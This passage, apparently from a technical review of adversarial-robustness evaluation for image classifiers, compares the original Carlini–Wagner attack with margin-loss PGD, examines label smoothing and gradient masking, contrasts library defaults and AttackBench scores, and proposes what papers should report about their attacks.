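With $c = 0.1$ and the smoothed network's typical gap of 0.75, the limit is 0.19, about a third of the budget. With a gap of 20, as in the unsmoothed network, the limit is 1.0. Real networks aren't linear, and the calculation assumes the squared distance used in Carlini's code. But the calculation suggests that some of the 37.83% comes from a $c$ that was too small for compressed logits, which a search over $c$ would have corrected.

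Starting from the black image avoids this problem because the network probably misclassifies it already, so the attack doesn't have to overcome the distance term to succeed. The distance term pulls the image toward the original, and the attack only has to keep the misclassified image closest to the original that it finds along the way. The attack also uses gradients from a region that label smoothing may not have flattened.

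The starting image may have been grey rather than black. The tanh substitution can't represent a completely black pixel, and setting all its free variables to zero gives mid-grey. Either way, the attack began far outside the budget. A black image and a uniform mid-grey one are an L2 distance of 27.7 apart, about 50 times the budget.

### Was PGD the problem?

Fu and colleagues conclude that the original attack breaks the smoothed network when it follows the 2016 paper strictly, and that the choice of starting point is key. Their results support the claim about the starting point better than the claim about following the paper. The 2016 paper describes random starts near the original image and doesn't mention starting from a black one. From the public code's starting point, the attack failed on more than a third of the images.

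ODI is stronger evidence that the starting point matters, and it shows that PGD can break this network. After its first two steps, ODI is margin-loss PGD with sign steps and projection onto the same budget of 8/255. Fu and colleagues gave it the same number of steps and step size as their single-start version. ODI left 0.15% accuracy and the single-start version left 74.10%, so the problem was in how they had started and repeated the attack.

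ODI had 20 restarts, however, so the number of attempts could explain part of the difference. Real starts aren't independent, though. If each had an independent 26% chance of success on every image, 20 starts would leave only about 0.25% accuracy, whereas MultiTargeted still left 25.02% after 18 random starts, two for each target class.

Tests on other defences suggest that better starts matter more than extra ones. Tashiro and colleagues compared uniform and ODI starts on six defences. On the defence with the largest difference, accuracy was 59.69% with one uniform start, 56.49% with 20, and 39.52% with 20 ODI starts. On the other five, ODI starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 4.5 points more than uniform starts did.

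Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, ran PGD with 100 random starts and 400 steps from each. On Adversarial Interpolation, a defence that trains with modified labels, accuracy fell only from 72.48% to 70.70%. Their own attack lowered it to 45.07%.

APGD's result suggests that step size matters as well as the starting point. APGD used the same loss and the same kind of random start as PGD-20, with at most one restart, yet it reduced accuracy to 6.86%. The main difference was its first step of $2\epsilon$, which is 20 times as long as PGD-20's. A few steps of that size have much the same effect as a new starting point. ODI's two steps of $\epsilon$ are also large and move the image away from the region where small steps get stuck.

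Fu and colleagues rank changing the starting point as the most effective remedy, followed by taking larger steps and then by using different losses. This ranking is tentative because their three attacks differ in several ways at once. They also tested their own fixed-budget attack, which uses a tanh substitution and ordinary gradient steps. This attack also worked much better on the smoothed network with larger steps, but the step size made little difference on the two adversarially trained networks.

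### Why the gradient points the wrong way

Fu and colleagues suggest that compressing the logits moves the decision boundary further from the image, so fewer adversarial examples lie within the budget. But in their own experiments, ODI found adversarial examples within the budget for nearly every image, which is evidence against this explanation. They acknowledge that they have not found the underlying reason.

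Ma and colleagues offer a better explanation. Each term of the margin loss, $Z_m - Z_y$, has its own gradient. Label smoothing makes the wrong classes' logits nearly uniform, which shrinks their gradients. The gradient of the true class's logit then determines the attack's direction, even where the two gradients conflict.

Suppose that raising a pixel lowers the true class's logit at a rate of 1 and the runner-up's at a rate of 0.1. The gap closes at a rate of 0.9, so margin-loss PGD raises the pixel. If the true class's logit soon levels off, the attack gets stuck. Lowering the pixel might have worked, because the runner-up's logit could rise steeply further on, but the local gradient does not reflect this. Ma and colleagues show a real case in the Adversarial Interpolation network, where the margin loss was flat in the direction that lowered the true class's logit and rose sharply in the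 opposite direction.

Their Margin Decomposition attack uses only one of the two terms for the first 20 of its 100 steps, then maximises the full margin loss. It switches the starting term with each restart. Like APGD, it begins with a step size of $2\epsilon$.

Ma and colleagues also trained their own networks with and without label smoothing, using a factor of 0.5:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Margin Decomposition |
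|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, smoothed labels | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, smoothed labels | 51.15% | 44.54% |

In both cases, label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD without making the network more robust. The effect on the ordinary network was much smaller than in Fu and colleagues' study, probably because the smoothing was weaker and PGD had 100 steps and five restarts. The Margin Decomposition results fit the imbalanced-gradients explanation well, although Fu and colleagues consider it too absolute.

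### Label smoothing with adversarial training

The adversarially trained networks in that comparison are more worrying, because 51.15% is a believable result for a real defence. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) found that the effect depends heavily on how the adversarial training examples are generated. When they trained a network on one-step examples that began at a large random offset, its accuracy under PGD-20 was 0% without label smoothing and about 75% with a smoothing factor of 0.75. The effect was much smaller when they generated the training examples with ten steps.

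Other methods that restrict the logits have similar problems. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) examined defences that penalise large logits or large differences between the logits of two images. Two of them made the loss harder to optimise without making the network robust, and the paper recommends many random restarts and a systematic search over PGD's settings. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used APGD with five restarts and found that such methods don't make networks robust enough on their own, but that combining them with adversarial training could work better than adversarial training alone.

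The usual checks for gradient masking may not separate the two cases. Ma and colleagues applied five of them to four defences with imbalanced gradients, three of which combine label smoothing with adversarial training. PGD beat the one-step attack on all four and always succeeded without a distance limit. Transfer attacks and a gradient-free attack did worse than PGD, and 100,000 random samples per image found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. All four defences passed every check, yet Margin Decomposition reduced their accuracy by 21 to 28 points more than PGD did.

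## What papers and software run when they report a CW attack

Fu and colleagues use the name PGD-CW for their attack that changes only PGD's loss, and CW for the one based on the 2016 algorithm. Many other papers would call both "CW", a habit that goes back to the 2017 paper that set out PGD.

### How an algorithm's name became the name of a loss

Mądry and colleagues list their attacks before giving their results. For the attacks from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper, they explain, "We use their suggested loss function and minimize it using PGD." The "Method" column in the results tables labels this CW, or CW+ for a version with $\kappa = 50$. Someone who reads only the tables could therefore mistake CW for a different algorithm from PGD.

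The choice of $\kappa$ made almost no difference in direct attacks on the MNIST network, where accuracy was 94.0% under CW and 93.9% under CW+. It mattered slightly more in transfer attacks, which used adversarial examples built on a separately trained copy of the network. With 40 steps for each transfer attack, accuracy was 97.0% under CW, 96.4% under CW+ and 96.0% under PGD with cross-entropy.

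The gap in the transfer test was much larger on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy was 78.7% on examples from 30 steps of CW and 64.2% on examples from only seven steps of standard PGD. A low $\kappa$ would explain this, because an image barely over the copy's boundary may still be on the correct side of the other network's boundary.

In *mnist challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited researchers to attack an MNIST network by changing each pixel by at most 0.3. In their code, PGD's loss can be set to `xent` for cross-entropy or `cw` for "the loss function of Carlini and Wagner". The public leaderboard labels attacks more clearly than the paper does, with entries such as "100-step PGD on the CW loss" and "FGSM on the CW loss" (FGSM is the fast gradient sign method). Three pairs of its initial white-box entries differ only in the loss, and in each pair the network's accuracy was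 higher with the Carlini–Wagner loss, by at most 0.52 points.

In the PGD code that the group released, the `cw` option computes

$$L = -\max\Big(Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i + 50,\; 0\Big)$$

PGD raises this loss until a wrong class leads the true one by 50 logits. The option named `cw` therefore corresponds to the paper's CW+, not its CW. Two researchers following Mądry and colleagues could use different values of $\kappa$ if one used the code and the other used the paper's description.

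Later PGD scripts repeat this code almost unchanged, often including the constant 50. The constant also appears in graphwar, a library for attacking neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, where the attacker changes connections instead of pixels.

Some copies also compute the largest wrong logit incorrectly, by setting the true class's entry to zero and taking the maximum of the whole list. If the logits are 4, −1 and −2 and the first class is the true one, the code returns 0 instead of −1. The largest wrong logit then contributes nothing to the gradient, so the attack optimizes only for a lower true logit. Other copies avoid this problem by subtracting a large number from the true class's entry, such as 1,000 in graphwar.

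By 2020, Fu and colleagues could describe PGD-CW as "a way to realize CW attack in most defense papers". They didn't count papers, so "most" is an impression, but the practice is easy to find. They list four ways in which the original attack differs from PGD:

- It can start at any point, including one outside the budget.
- It keeps pixels valid by substituting variables instead of projecting.
- It follows the gradient instead of the gradient's sign.
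- It needs tuning, including the choice of $c$, the number of steps and the step size.

The list is useful, but it omits the most important difference, which is that one attack minimises distance while the other searches within a fixed budget. The distance term does appear in the discussion of the results. The third item is only partly right, for the reasons given in the earlier comparison of Adam with sign steps.

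Even their own paper uses the label "CW" ambiguously. In their transfer test, adversarial examples from an attack listed only as "CW" left the label-smoothed network with 9.23% accuracy. They had run two attacks that could go by that name, and they don't specify which one produced these examples.

### Sorting recent papers by the attack they ran

Some papers use a label that makes the algorithm clear. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) uses the name PGD-cw. In its setting, a server combines the predictions of several clients' models, and an attacker can replace up to a set number of clients' predictions with any valid probabilities. There is no small perturbation to minimise, so the original Carlini–Wagner attack would have no obvious use here, but PGD with a different loss does. With four of 17 clients corrupted, PGD-cw was the most damaging of six attacks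 on all four standard methods of combining predictions. On CIFAR-10 it reduced their accuracy to between 24.6% and 27.8%.

SecML-Torch's tutorial *Defeating Zero Gradients* also keeps the name PGD when it changes the loss to fix a failed attack, and its subtitle is "Using PGD with a Different Loss". Before the change, it attacks a distilled MNIST network with 200 steps of 0.005 and a budget of 0.3, and the network's accuracy stays at 100%. Sixty steps are enough to use the whole budget, so a lack of steps isn't the problem.

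Other papers, including two mentioned earlier, use the Carlini–Wagner name for margin-loss PGD. *CARD* includes enough information for readers to work out what "CW-20" means, but *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* could give them a wrong idea of the 2016 attack.

Some papers still run the original algorithm, including *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. In AttackBench, their benchmark of attack software, Cinà and colleagues classify CW as a minimum-distance attack and call the loss "difference of logits", so the attack and the loss have separate names and can't be confused.

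| Work | Label | What it ran | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, *mnist challenge* | PGD on the CW loss | Margin-loss PGD | Accuracy at ε = 0.3 |
| Fu and colleagues | PGD-CW | Margin-loss PGD | Accuracy at ε = 8/255 |
| Dhasade and colleagues | PGD-cw | PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss | Accuracy with a set number of corrupted clients |
| Mądry and colleagues | CW, CW+ | Margin-loss PGD | Accuracy at a fixed ε |
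| *CARD* | CW-20 | Margin-loss PGD | Accuracy at a fixed ε |
| *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting* | CW | Margin-loss PGD | Accuracy at a fixed ε |
| *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers* | CW | Original attack | Average distance |
| Cinà and colleagues | CW | Original attack, with fewer steps | Distance for each image |

Some attacks fit neither description, such as Tramèr's 2017 adaptation, which uses a fixed budget, and Fu and colleagues' version of the original attack, which uses a fixed $c$.

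Readers can't tell from a citation alone which CW attack a paper uses. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists CW with PGD and AutoAttack as strategies for generating adversarial examples. It then defines the "most adversarial example" as the one with the largest margin within an L-infinity budget, which is the goal of margin-loss PGD, not of the original attack. The definition also differs from the 2016 paper in its loss, because it computes the margin from the network's probabilities rather than its logits.

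### Default settings in six implementations

A library's "Carlini–Wagner L2 attack" is usually the original type of attack, but the amount of searching varies greatly. The table shows the default settings in Carlini's reference code and five libraries. ART is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

| Software | Search rounds over c | Steps per round | Learning rate | Initial c | Pixel limits | Start |
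|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference code | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Tanh | Original image |
| Foolbox 3 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Tanh | Original image |
| advertorch | 9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Tanh | Original image |
| CleverHans 4 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | Tanh | Original image |
| ART | 10 | 10 | 0.01, adjusted at each step | 0.01 | Tanh | Original image |
| torchattacks 3 | None | 50 | 0.01 | 1, fixed | Tanh | Original image |

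The default maximum number of steps ranges from 50 in torchattacks to 90,000 in the reference code, Foolbox and advertorch, though early stopping can shorten the longer runs. ART's 100 steps aren't directly comparable, because ART tries several step lengths at each one instead of using Adam. "The CW attack with default settings" in a paper could therefore refer to a very thorough search or a very short one.

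Only torchattacks omits the search over $c$, so its fixed value of 1 will be too small for some images and needlessly large for others. Its short default run also limits how much pixels can change. Fifty Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.01 change the free variable by about 0.5, which can change a mid-grey pixel by 0.23 but can brighten a pixel five levels above black by only about 0.03.

Defaults also change between versions. Older releases of Foolbox used five rounds of 1,000 steps, as Perceptron Robustness Benchmark still does. If a paper names Foolbox but not the version, the number of steps can therefore be uncertain by a factor of 18.

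Perceptron Robustness Benchmark also differs from the reference code when pixel values don't run from 0 to 1, because it rescales the squared distance to match the pixel range. Without this correction, switching to a 0–255 scale would make squared distances 65,025 times larger, and $c$ would have to grow by the same factor to compensate. In the earlier linear example, the smallest successful $c$ would rise from 0.25 to about 16,000. A search that starts at 0.001 and multiplies $c$ by 10 after each failure wouldn't succeed until its ninth and last round, leaving none to refine $c$.

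A researcher who runs PGD and CW from the same library can make a more basic mistake by comparing their results directly. By default, torchattacks gives PGD an L-infinity budget of 8/255, ten steps of 2/255 and a random start, but its CW attack has no budget. If the researcher measures accuracy on the images each attack returns, the PGD result is for perturbations of up to 8/255, while the CW result counts successes at any distance.

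### The same attack in different libraries

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, drawn from six libraries and the original authors' code. They found that implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. They kept the default settings for most attacks but shortened CW, because its usual 10,000 steps per round would have far exceeded their limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

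The table gives their scores, out of 100, for five implementations of the L2 Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 networks. AdvLib is Adversarial Library, another collection of attacks.

| Network | AdvLib | Foolbox | CleverHans | ART | torchattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.0 | 95.8 | 95.5 | 84.8 | 65.3 |
| Certified defence | 58.2 | 58.3 | 44.0 | 46.6 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 81.3 | 77.0 | 95.2 | 88.6 | 44.8 |
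| Defence that obscures gradients | 79.0 | 67.3 | 61.2 | 58.0 | 69.3 |
| Adversarial training with extra generated data | 94.4 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 68.8 | 84.4 |

AdvLib, Foolbox and CleverHans scored almost the same on the undefended network, so a quick test there would miss their differences on other networks. AdvLib scored 17.8 points higher than CleverHans on the network that obscures gradients, but 13.9 points lower on the network trained for unseen attacks. No implementation was best on every network, and the largest gap between two of them was just over 50 points.

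Some of the lower scores come from attacks that failed outright. On the network in the last row, even with no distance limit, ART's implementation succeeded on only 61.2% of images and torchattacks' on 72.9%, while Foolbox's succeeded on all of them. A researcher who relied on ART in this shortened form would have reported at least 38.8% accuracy at any distance limit.

In other cases, the attack always succeeded but found images far from the originals. On the network trained for unseen attacks, torchattacks and AdvLib's L-infinity version of CW both had a 100% success rate, but torchattacks scored 44.8 and AdvLib scored 0.6. ART's L-infinity version scored 61.7. Reporting only success rates, without distances, would have hidden these differences.

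Cinà and colleagues traced one source of extra cost to how a CW implementation computes the margin loss's gradient. It computes the gradients of the two logits separately and then subtracts them. The result is the same as the gradient of the difference:

$$\nabla(Z_i - Z_t) = \nabla Z_i - \nabla Z_t$$

But it takes two backward passes per step instead of one, so the attack can take fewer steps for the same number of passes. ART's L2 implementation works this way, using 475 forward and 1,524 backward passes on the undefended network.

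Implementations of APGD can differ in similar ways. ART's version starts from five random points by default, while AdvLib's and the original start from one. With a fixed number of passes, the extra starts left ART's version too few passes to search smaller perturbation budgets. Its average score for L1 distance on CIFAR-10 was about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original.

On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 95.9% for L2 distance and 97% for L-infinity, while the original APGD code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. AdvLib used the DLR loss and the original used cross-entropy. Cinà and colleagues didn't test the effect of the loss separately, so that difference may not explain the whole gap. Both programs are called APGD although their losses differ, while PGD goes by two names depending on its loss.

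Batch size can also matter. With the usual batches of 128 images, torchattacks' APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. Its 5.2% success rate must therefore have come from images that the network already misclassified. With a batch size of one, the same implementation tied for the highest score for L-infinity distance, 98.5%.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that researchers need to check attack code before using it to evaluate a network. They note that library developers often rewrite attacks without testing them against the original code. This advice applies especially to the original Carlini–Wagner attack, because its results depend on many settings.

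### Why researchers substitute margin-loss PGD

The most obvious reason to run a PGD approximation is that it takes less compute. One default run of the original attack can take as many gradients as thousands of runs of 20-step PGD, which may be too many for a researcher comparing several defences, each with several training runs.

A fixed budget also makes scientific sense because many defences claim robustness at one particular ε, and margin-loss PGD tests such a claim directly. The MNIST challenge set a fixed budget too, which the original L-infinity attack could meet only after a slow search.

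Many researchers probably used the `cw` option in a PGD script they inherited, without deliberately choosing that attack. Later papers then need to use the same attack to make their results comparable, even if its label is misleading.

The loss was arguably the 2016 paper's most lasting contribution. According to Cinà and colleagues, most current attacks use cross-entropy, the 2016 paper's difference of logits, or the DLR loss, which builds on that difference. The rest of the original algorithm has had less influence on the strongest attacks. Nearly all the top performers in AttackBench normalise the gradient or use only its sign, none of those ranked first uses a fixed step size, and only a few use Adam or momentum. On this view, margin-loss PGD keeps the best part of the 2016 attack, its loss, and replaces the rest with something faster.

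These are good reasons to run margin-loss PGD, which finds genuine adversarial examples, but not to call it the Carlini–Wagner attack. That name makes the PGD and CW columns in a table look like two independent tests, when both may use the same steps, projection and starting points. On Fu and colleagues' label-smoothed network, the two versions of PGD gave results within a point of each other, and both were badly wrong.

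### What a paper should report

When a paper doesn't identify its attack, readers can often infer it from the reported settings and results. A name such as CW-20, an L-infinity budget and the same step size as PGD all suggest margin-loss PGD. An initial constant, a number of binary search steps and a mean L2 distance suggest the original attack. Accuracy at a fixed L2 budget could come from either.

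Readers shouldn't have to guess. A paper that reports a CW attack should give:

- **The problem:** whether the attack minimises distance or searches within a budget, the type of distance, and ε with the pixel scale.
- **The loss:** its formula, whether it uses logits or probabilities, the value of κ, and whether the attack is targeted.
- **The search:** for the original attack, the initial $c$, the number of rounds, the steps per round, the optimiser and the learning rate. For PGD, the step size, the number of steps, and whether it uses the gradient or its sign.
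- **Pixel limits and starting points:** how the attack keeps pixels valid, where it starts, and how many restarts it uses.
- **The code:** the library and version, with any changes to the defaults.
- **The result:** for a minimum-distance attack, the success rate and how the average treats failures. If the paper converts distances to accuracy, it should also give the budget.

A paper that uses margin-loss PGD can report most of its settings in one sentence, such as "We ran untargeted L-infinity PGD on the logit margin loss with κ = 50, ε = 8/255 on a 0–1 pixel scale, 20 sign steps of 2/255, clipping to the valid range, and one uniformly random start."

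A paper that runs the original attack could write, "We ran the untargeted Carlini–Wagner L2 attack from Foolbox 3 with the tanh substitution, κ = 0, and Adam at a learning rate of 0.01. We used nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps, with an initial c of 0.001, and started each round at the original image. We report the median distance, counting failures as infinite."

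## How the attacks compare when measured

Changing only the loss in PGD can leave a network's measured accuracy where it was or lower it by 88 percentage points. Park, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Output Randomization*, found both results on CIFAR-10. They trained one architecture, a wide residual network, in four ways and attacked each version with ten steps of PGD. They used cross-entropy in one test and the margin loss in the other, and labelled the results PGD(Xent) and PGD(CW). The accuracies, in percent, were:

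| Training | No attack | Cross-entropy PGD | Margin-loss PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.32 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 86.30 | 47.95 | 48.61 |
| Output randomisation | 94.38 | 88.07 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial and output randomisation | 88.92 | 82.03 | 42.09 |

Output randomisation, the paper's own defence, adds noise to the logits during training. The paper gives the budget as 0.8, probably a misprint for the usual 8 on a 0–255 scale, since the step size is 2.

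### Undefended networks

Both versions of PGD reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero, so accuracy doesn't reveal which attack is stronger there. Distances can. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack with DeepFool, a fast minimum-distance attack. DeepFool treats the network as linear, computes the nearest point on a boundary between classes, moves the image there, and repeats until the network misclassifies it. It then stops, without trying to bring the image closer to the original. Both attacks succeeded on every image, with these mean L2 distances:

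| Dataset | Original L2 attack | DeepFool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest target | 1.36 | 2.11 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target | 0.17 | 0.85 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.32 | 0.91 | 2.8 |

The paper's claim of a 2- to 10-fold reduction overstates the L2 result on MNIST. The comparison on the two smaller datasets also favours the new attack, because Carlini and Wagner targeted every wrong class and kept the nearest result, while DeepFool made a single attempt. Carlini and Wagner's attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and it also appears in AttackBench, where Cinà and colleagues gave the best implementation of the original L2 attack 96.0 points out of 100 and DeepFool 67.2 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

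Attacks that differ this much in distance can have the same success rate at a fixed budget. The usual CIFAR-10 budget, 8/255 in L-infinity distance, allows L2 changes of up to 1.74, twice DeepFool's mean. Undefended networks misclassify practically every image at that budget, so a better attack can barely lower their accuracy further. An L2 budget of 0.5 would probably distinguish the original attack from DeepFool on CIFAR-10, since it lies between their means, but it wouldn't distinguish two strong attacks that both find adversarial examples well within 0.5.

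Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, avoided this problem by choosing a budget for each network at which the best attack would leave roughly 50% accuracy. For an undefended ImageNet network, they chose an L-infinity budget of 0.0006, about 0.15 of a pixel level. At that budget, cross-entropy PGD left 51.0% accuracy and their own attack left 37.0%. At 8/255, a budget 52 times as large, both would presumably have left almost none. Saving the image to an ordinary file also erases changes of 0.15 of a level, so the gap between the two attacks matters for measuring distance but hardly at all for a practical attack.

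### Adversarially trained networks

On adversarially trained networks, switching PGD's loss usually changes accuracy by about a percentage point. In 20-step tests by Fu and colleagues, the margin loss lowered accuracy from 51.24% to 50.73% for Mądry and colleagues' method and from 55.09% to 53.69% for TRADES.

The margin loss isn't always stronger than cross-entropy. In Park and colleagues' tests, the wide adversarially trained network had 0.66 points more accuracy under the margin loss than under cross-entropy, but a narrower one had 1.10 points less (44.27% against 45.37%). The differences in the comparisons described earlier are much the same size, from 1.8 points less accuracy under the margin loss in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* to 0.8 points more on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 comparison, cross-entropy PGD was stronger by 0.27 points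 after 500 steps.

Differences this small can still affect comparisons between defences. TRADES led Mądry and colleagues' method by 3.85 points under cross-entropy but by 2.96 points under the margin loss, nearly a quarter less.

Running both versions is better than choosing one. Liu and colleagues found that each attack succeeded on between 1.5% and 2% of images where the other failed. Counting an image as robust only if both attacks fail would lower accuracy by more than most of the swaps above, although part of that drop would come from the second random start.

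It is harder to find tests that run the original attack and PGD at the same budget. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, ran both attacks against the adversarially trained network from the MNIST challenge. However, they deliberately dropped the challenge's L-infinity limit of 0.3. They also tested transfer rather than direct attacks, building the adversarial examples on three undefended networks and then trying them on the trained one. Their untargeted results on 1,000 images were:

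| Attack | Setting | Success | Mean L2 distance | Mean L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original L2 attack | κ = 10 | 4.9% | 1.70 | 0.424 |
| Original L2 attack | κ = 30 | 71.3% | 3.70 | 0.756 |
| Original L2 attack | κ = 50 | 99.1% | 5.60 | 0.937 |
| PGD, random start | ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 13.27 | 0.8 |
| PGD, original image | ε = 0.9 | 99.8% | 10.66 | 0.9 |

The 99.1% success rate doesn't contradict the network's claimed robustness to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, because those examples changed at least one pixel by 0.937 on average. If an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5, they could turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust.

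The table does show that the choice of problem affects the images. At κ = 50, the original attack's successful changes had 42% of the L2 distance of those made by PGD with a random start and 53% of those made by PGD from the original image, even though their L-infinity distance was larger. Sharma and Chen argue that PGD's changes are more visible for this reason and that L-infinity distance alone is a poor measure of visual distortion. This is an objection to the challenge's rules, and it gives little evidence about which attack works better under them.

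Cinà and colleagues compared the attacks more fairly on an adversarially trained network, because they searched over ε to get distances from PGD. For L2 distance on the CIFAR-10 network trained with extra generated data, the best of five implementations of the original attack scored 95.5 and the best of five PGD implementations scored 94.9. The worst scored 68.8 and 29.4 respectively, so the choice of library mattered far more than the choice between the two attacks.

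### Networks that mask their gradients

The choice of loss matters most on networks where cross-entropy PGD fails for reasons unrelated to robustness. Park and colleagues trained such a network by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 100 to its logits. To classify training images correctly despite the noise, the network has to make the true class's logit much larger than the others. They used no noise after training, so the network's answers are not random.

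Cross-entropy PGD left this network with 88.07% accuracy, only six points below its accuracy on unaltered images. Margin-loss PGD succeeded more than 99% of the time. On a narrower network with the same defence, accuracy was 84.99% under cross-entropy and 0.0% under the margin loss.

The results for the combined defence are more troubling, because the two losses lead to opposite conclusions. Under cross-entropy, adding output randomisation to adversarial training appears to raise robust accuracy from 47.95% to 82.03%. Under the margin loss, it lowers it from 48.61% to 42.09%. The narrower network shows the same reversal, with an apparent gain of 17 points under cross-entropy and a drop of almost 5 under the margin loss. Park and colleagues write that combining the defences helps offset the weaknesses of each. The combination does raise accuracy on unaltered images by 2.6 points on the wide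 network, but their margin-loss results show that it makes adversarial training less robust.

They suggest that cross-entropy PGD gets stuck in a local maximum, and that the margin loss avoids it by steering toward the most probable wrong class. Rounding is at least as likely an explanation. If two independent noise values each have a standard deviation of 100, their difference has a standard deviation of 141, so the network probably learned gaps of several hundred between its logits. Gaps that large would make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, as happens with defensive distillation.

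Dividing the logits by a constant before running cross-entropy PGD would have tested this explanation, but Park and colleagues don't report doing so. In their plot, the cross-entropy attack's loss rises gradually before it levels off, so at least some images had usable gradients. Rounding may therefore be only part of the cause.

They also ran the original L2 attack, but against a different defence, which adds noise to the network's output when someone uses it. The noise hindered the attack until they averaged over repeated queries. They didn't run the original attack on the networks where changing PGD's loss had such a large effect.

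The margin loss doesn't solve every case of gradient masking. On Fu and colleagues' label-smoothed network, it lowered accuracy by less than a point even though the network had almost no real robustness. Attacks without a step size aren't a general solution either, although *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* argues that FAB resists gradient masking, and is therefore more reliable than standard PGD, because it has no step size and isn't affected by rescaling the logits.

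FAB does resist rescaling, but rescaling is only one way to mask gradients, and a network in AttackBench contradicts the more general claim. The network's defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps as the pixels change. For L2 distance, FAB's original code scored 1.4 on this network, while the best scores were 79.0 for the original Carlini–Wagner attack and 80.3 for PGD. FAB still found adversarial examples for 93.6% of images, but they were very far from the originals. FAB estimates the distance to a boundary from the local gradient, and that estimate is probably useless where the output jumps.

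### Tests with tuned settings

An attack can do badly in a comparison because it was run with poor settings. Brendel and colleagues tried to prevent this by testing up to 96 combinations of settings for the original Carlini–Wagner attack, with five repetitions each. They also ran DDN, the attack that adjusts its distance after every step, and a new attack of their own. The new attack starts from an image of another class, searches along the line to the original image until it finds the boundary, and then follows the boundary toward the original. It uses the gap between logits to locate the boundary, so it keeps the idea behind the margin loss but doesn't need the constant $c$.

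The median L2 distances for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images were:

| Network | Original attack | DDN | Boundary-following attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
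| ImageNet, no defence | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The three attacks gave nearly the same results on the distilled network and on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. On the two ImageNet networks, the original attack clearly beat DDN. But on the adversarially trained MNIST network, the original attack overestimated the median distance by a factor of at least 2.8, despite the tuning. Tested with that attack at an L2 budget of 2, the network would appear to classify more than half the images correctly, although either of the other attacks makes it misclassify more than half.

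These results qualify the comparison in the DDN paper, where DDN and the original attack found almost equal mean distances on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Neither attack was reliably closer to the true minimum on every network.

Other attacks from 2019 also improved on both algorithms. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* reports that its randomized attack gives robust accuracy similar to or significantly lower than PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack do. The randomized attack doesn't use gradient descent, so its success is evidence that the tested networks had adversarial examples that gradient descent had missed.

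AttackBench is newer and covers far more software, but its limit of 2,000 passes per image leaves the original attack with about a ninetieth of the computation in its default run. For PGD, the same limit allows ten runs of about 100 steps each, one for every budget that the search over ε tries. The table gives L2 scores on the CIFAR-10 networks, using the implementation of each attack with the highest average, or one of them where several tie:

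| Network | Original attack | PGD | APGD | DDN | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.0 | 93.9 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 67.2 |
| Certified defence | 58.2 | 68.9 | 81.1 | 88.7 | 58.0 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 81.3 | 77.1 | 96.6 | 97.9 | 27.1 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 79.0 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 83.2 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial training with extra generated data | 94.4 | 94.9 | 96.0 | 96.6 | 50.0 |
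| Average | 81.8 | 83.0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 40.7 |

With this much computation, the original attack and plain PGD were about equally good, and both were well behind DDN and APGD. DDN is a minimum-distance attack and APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so neither type of attack had a clear advantage. The original attack's low score on the certified network may partly reflect its short run, but a researcher limited to 2,000 passes has little reason to choose it.

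The case for PGD is stronger for L-infinity distance. AdvLib's PGD averaged about 93 over the same five networks, while its Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 63. The Carlini–Wagner average includes a score of 0.6 on the network trained for unseen attacks, but PGD still leads by about 14 points without that network. On the network with extra generated data, the two were almost level, at 95.9 and 94.9.

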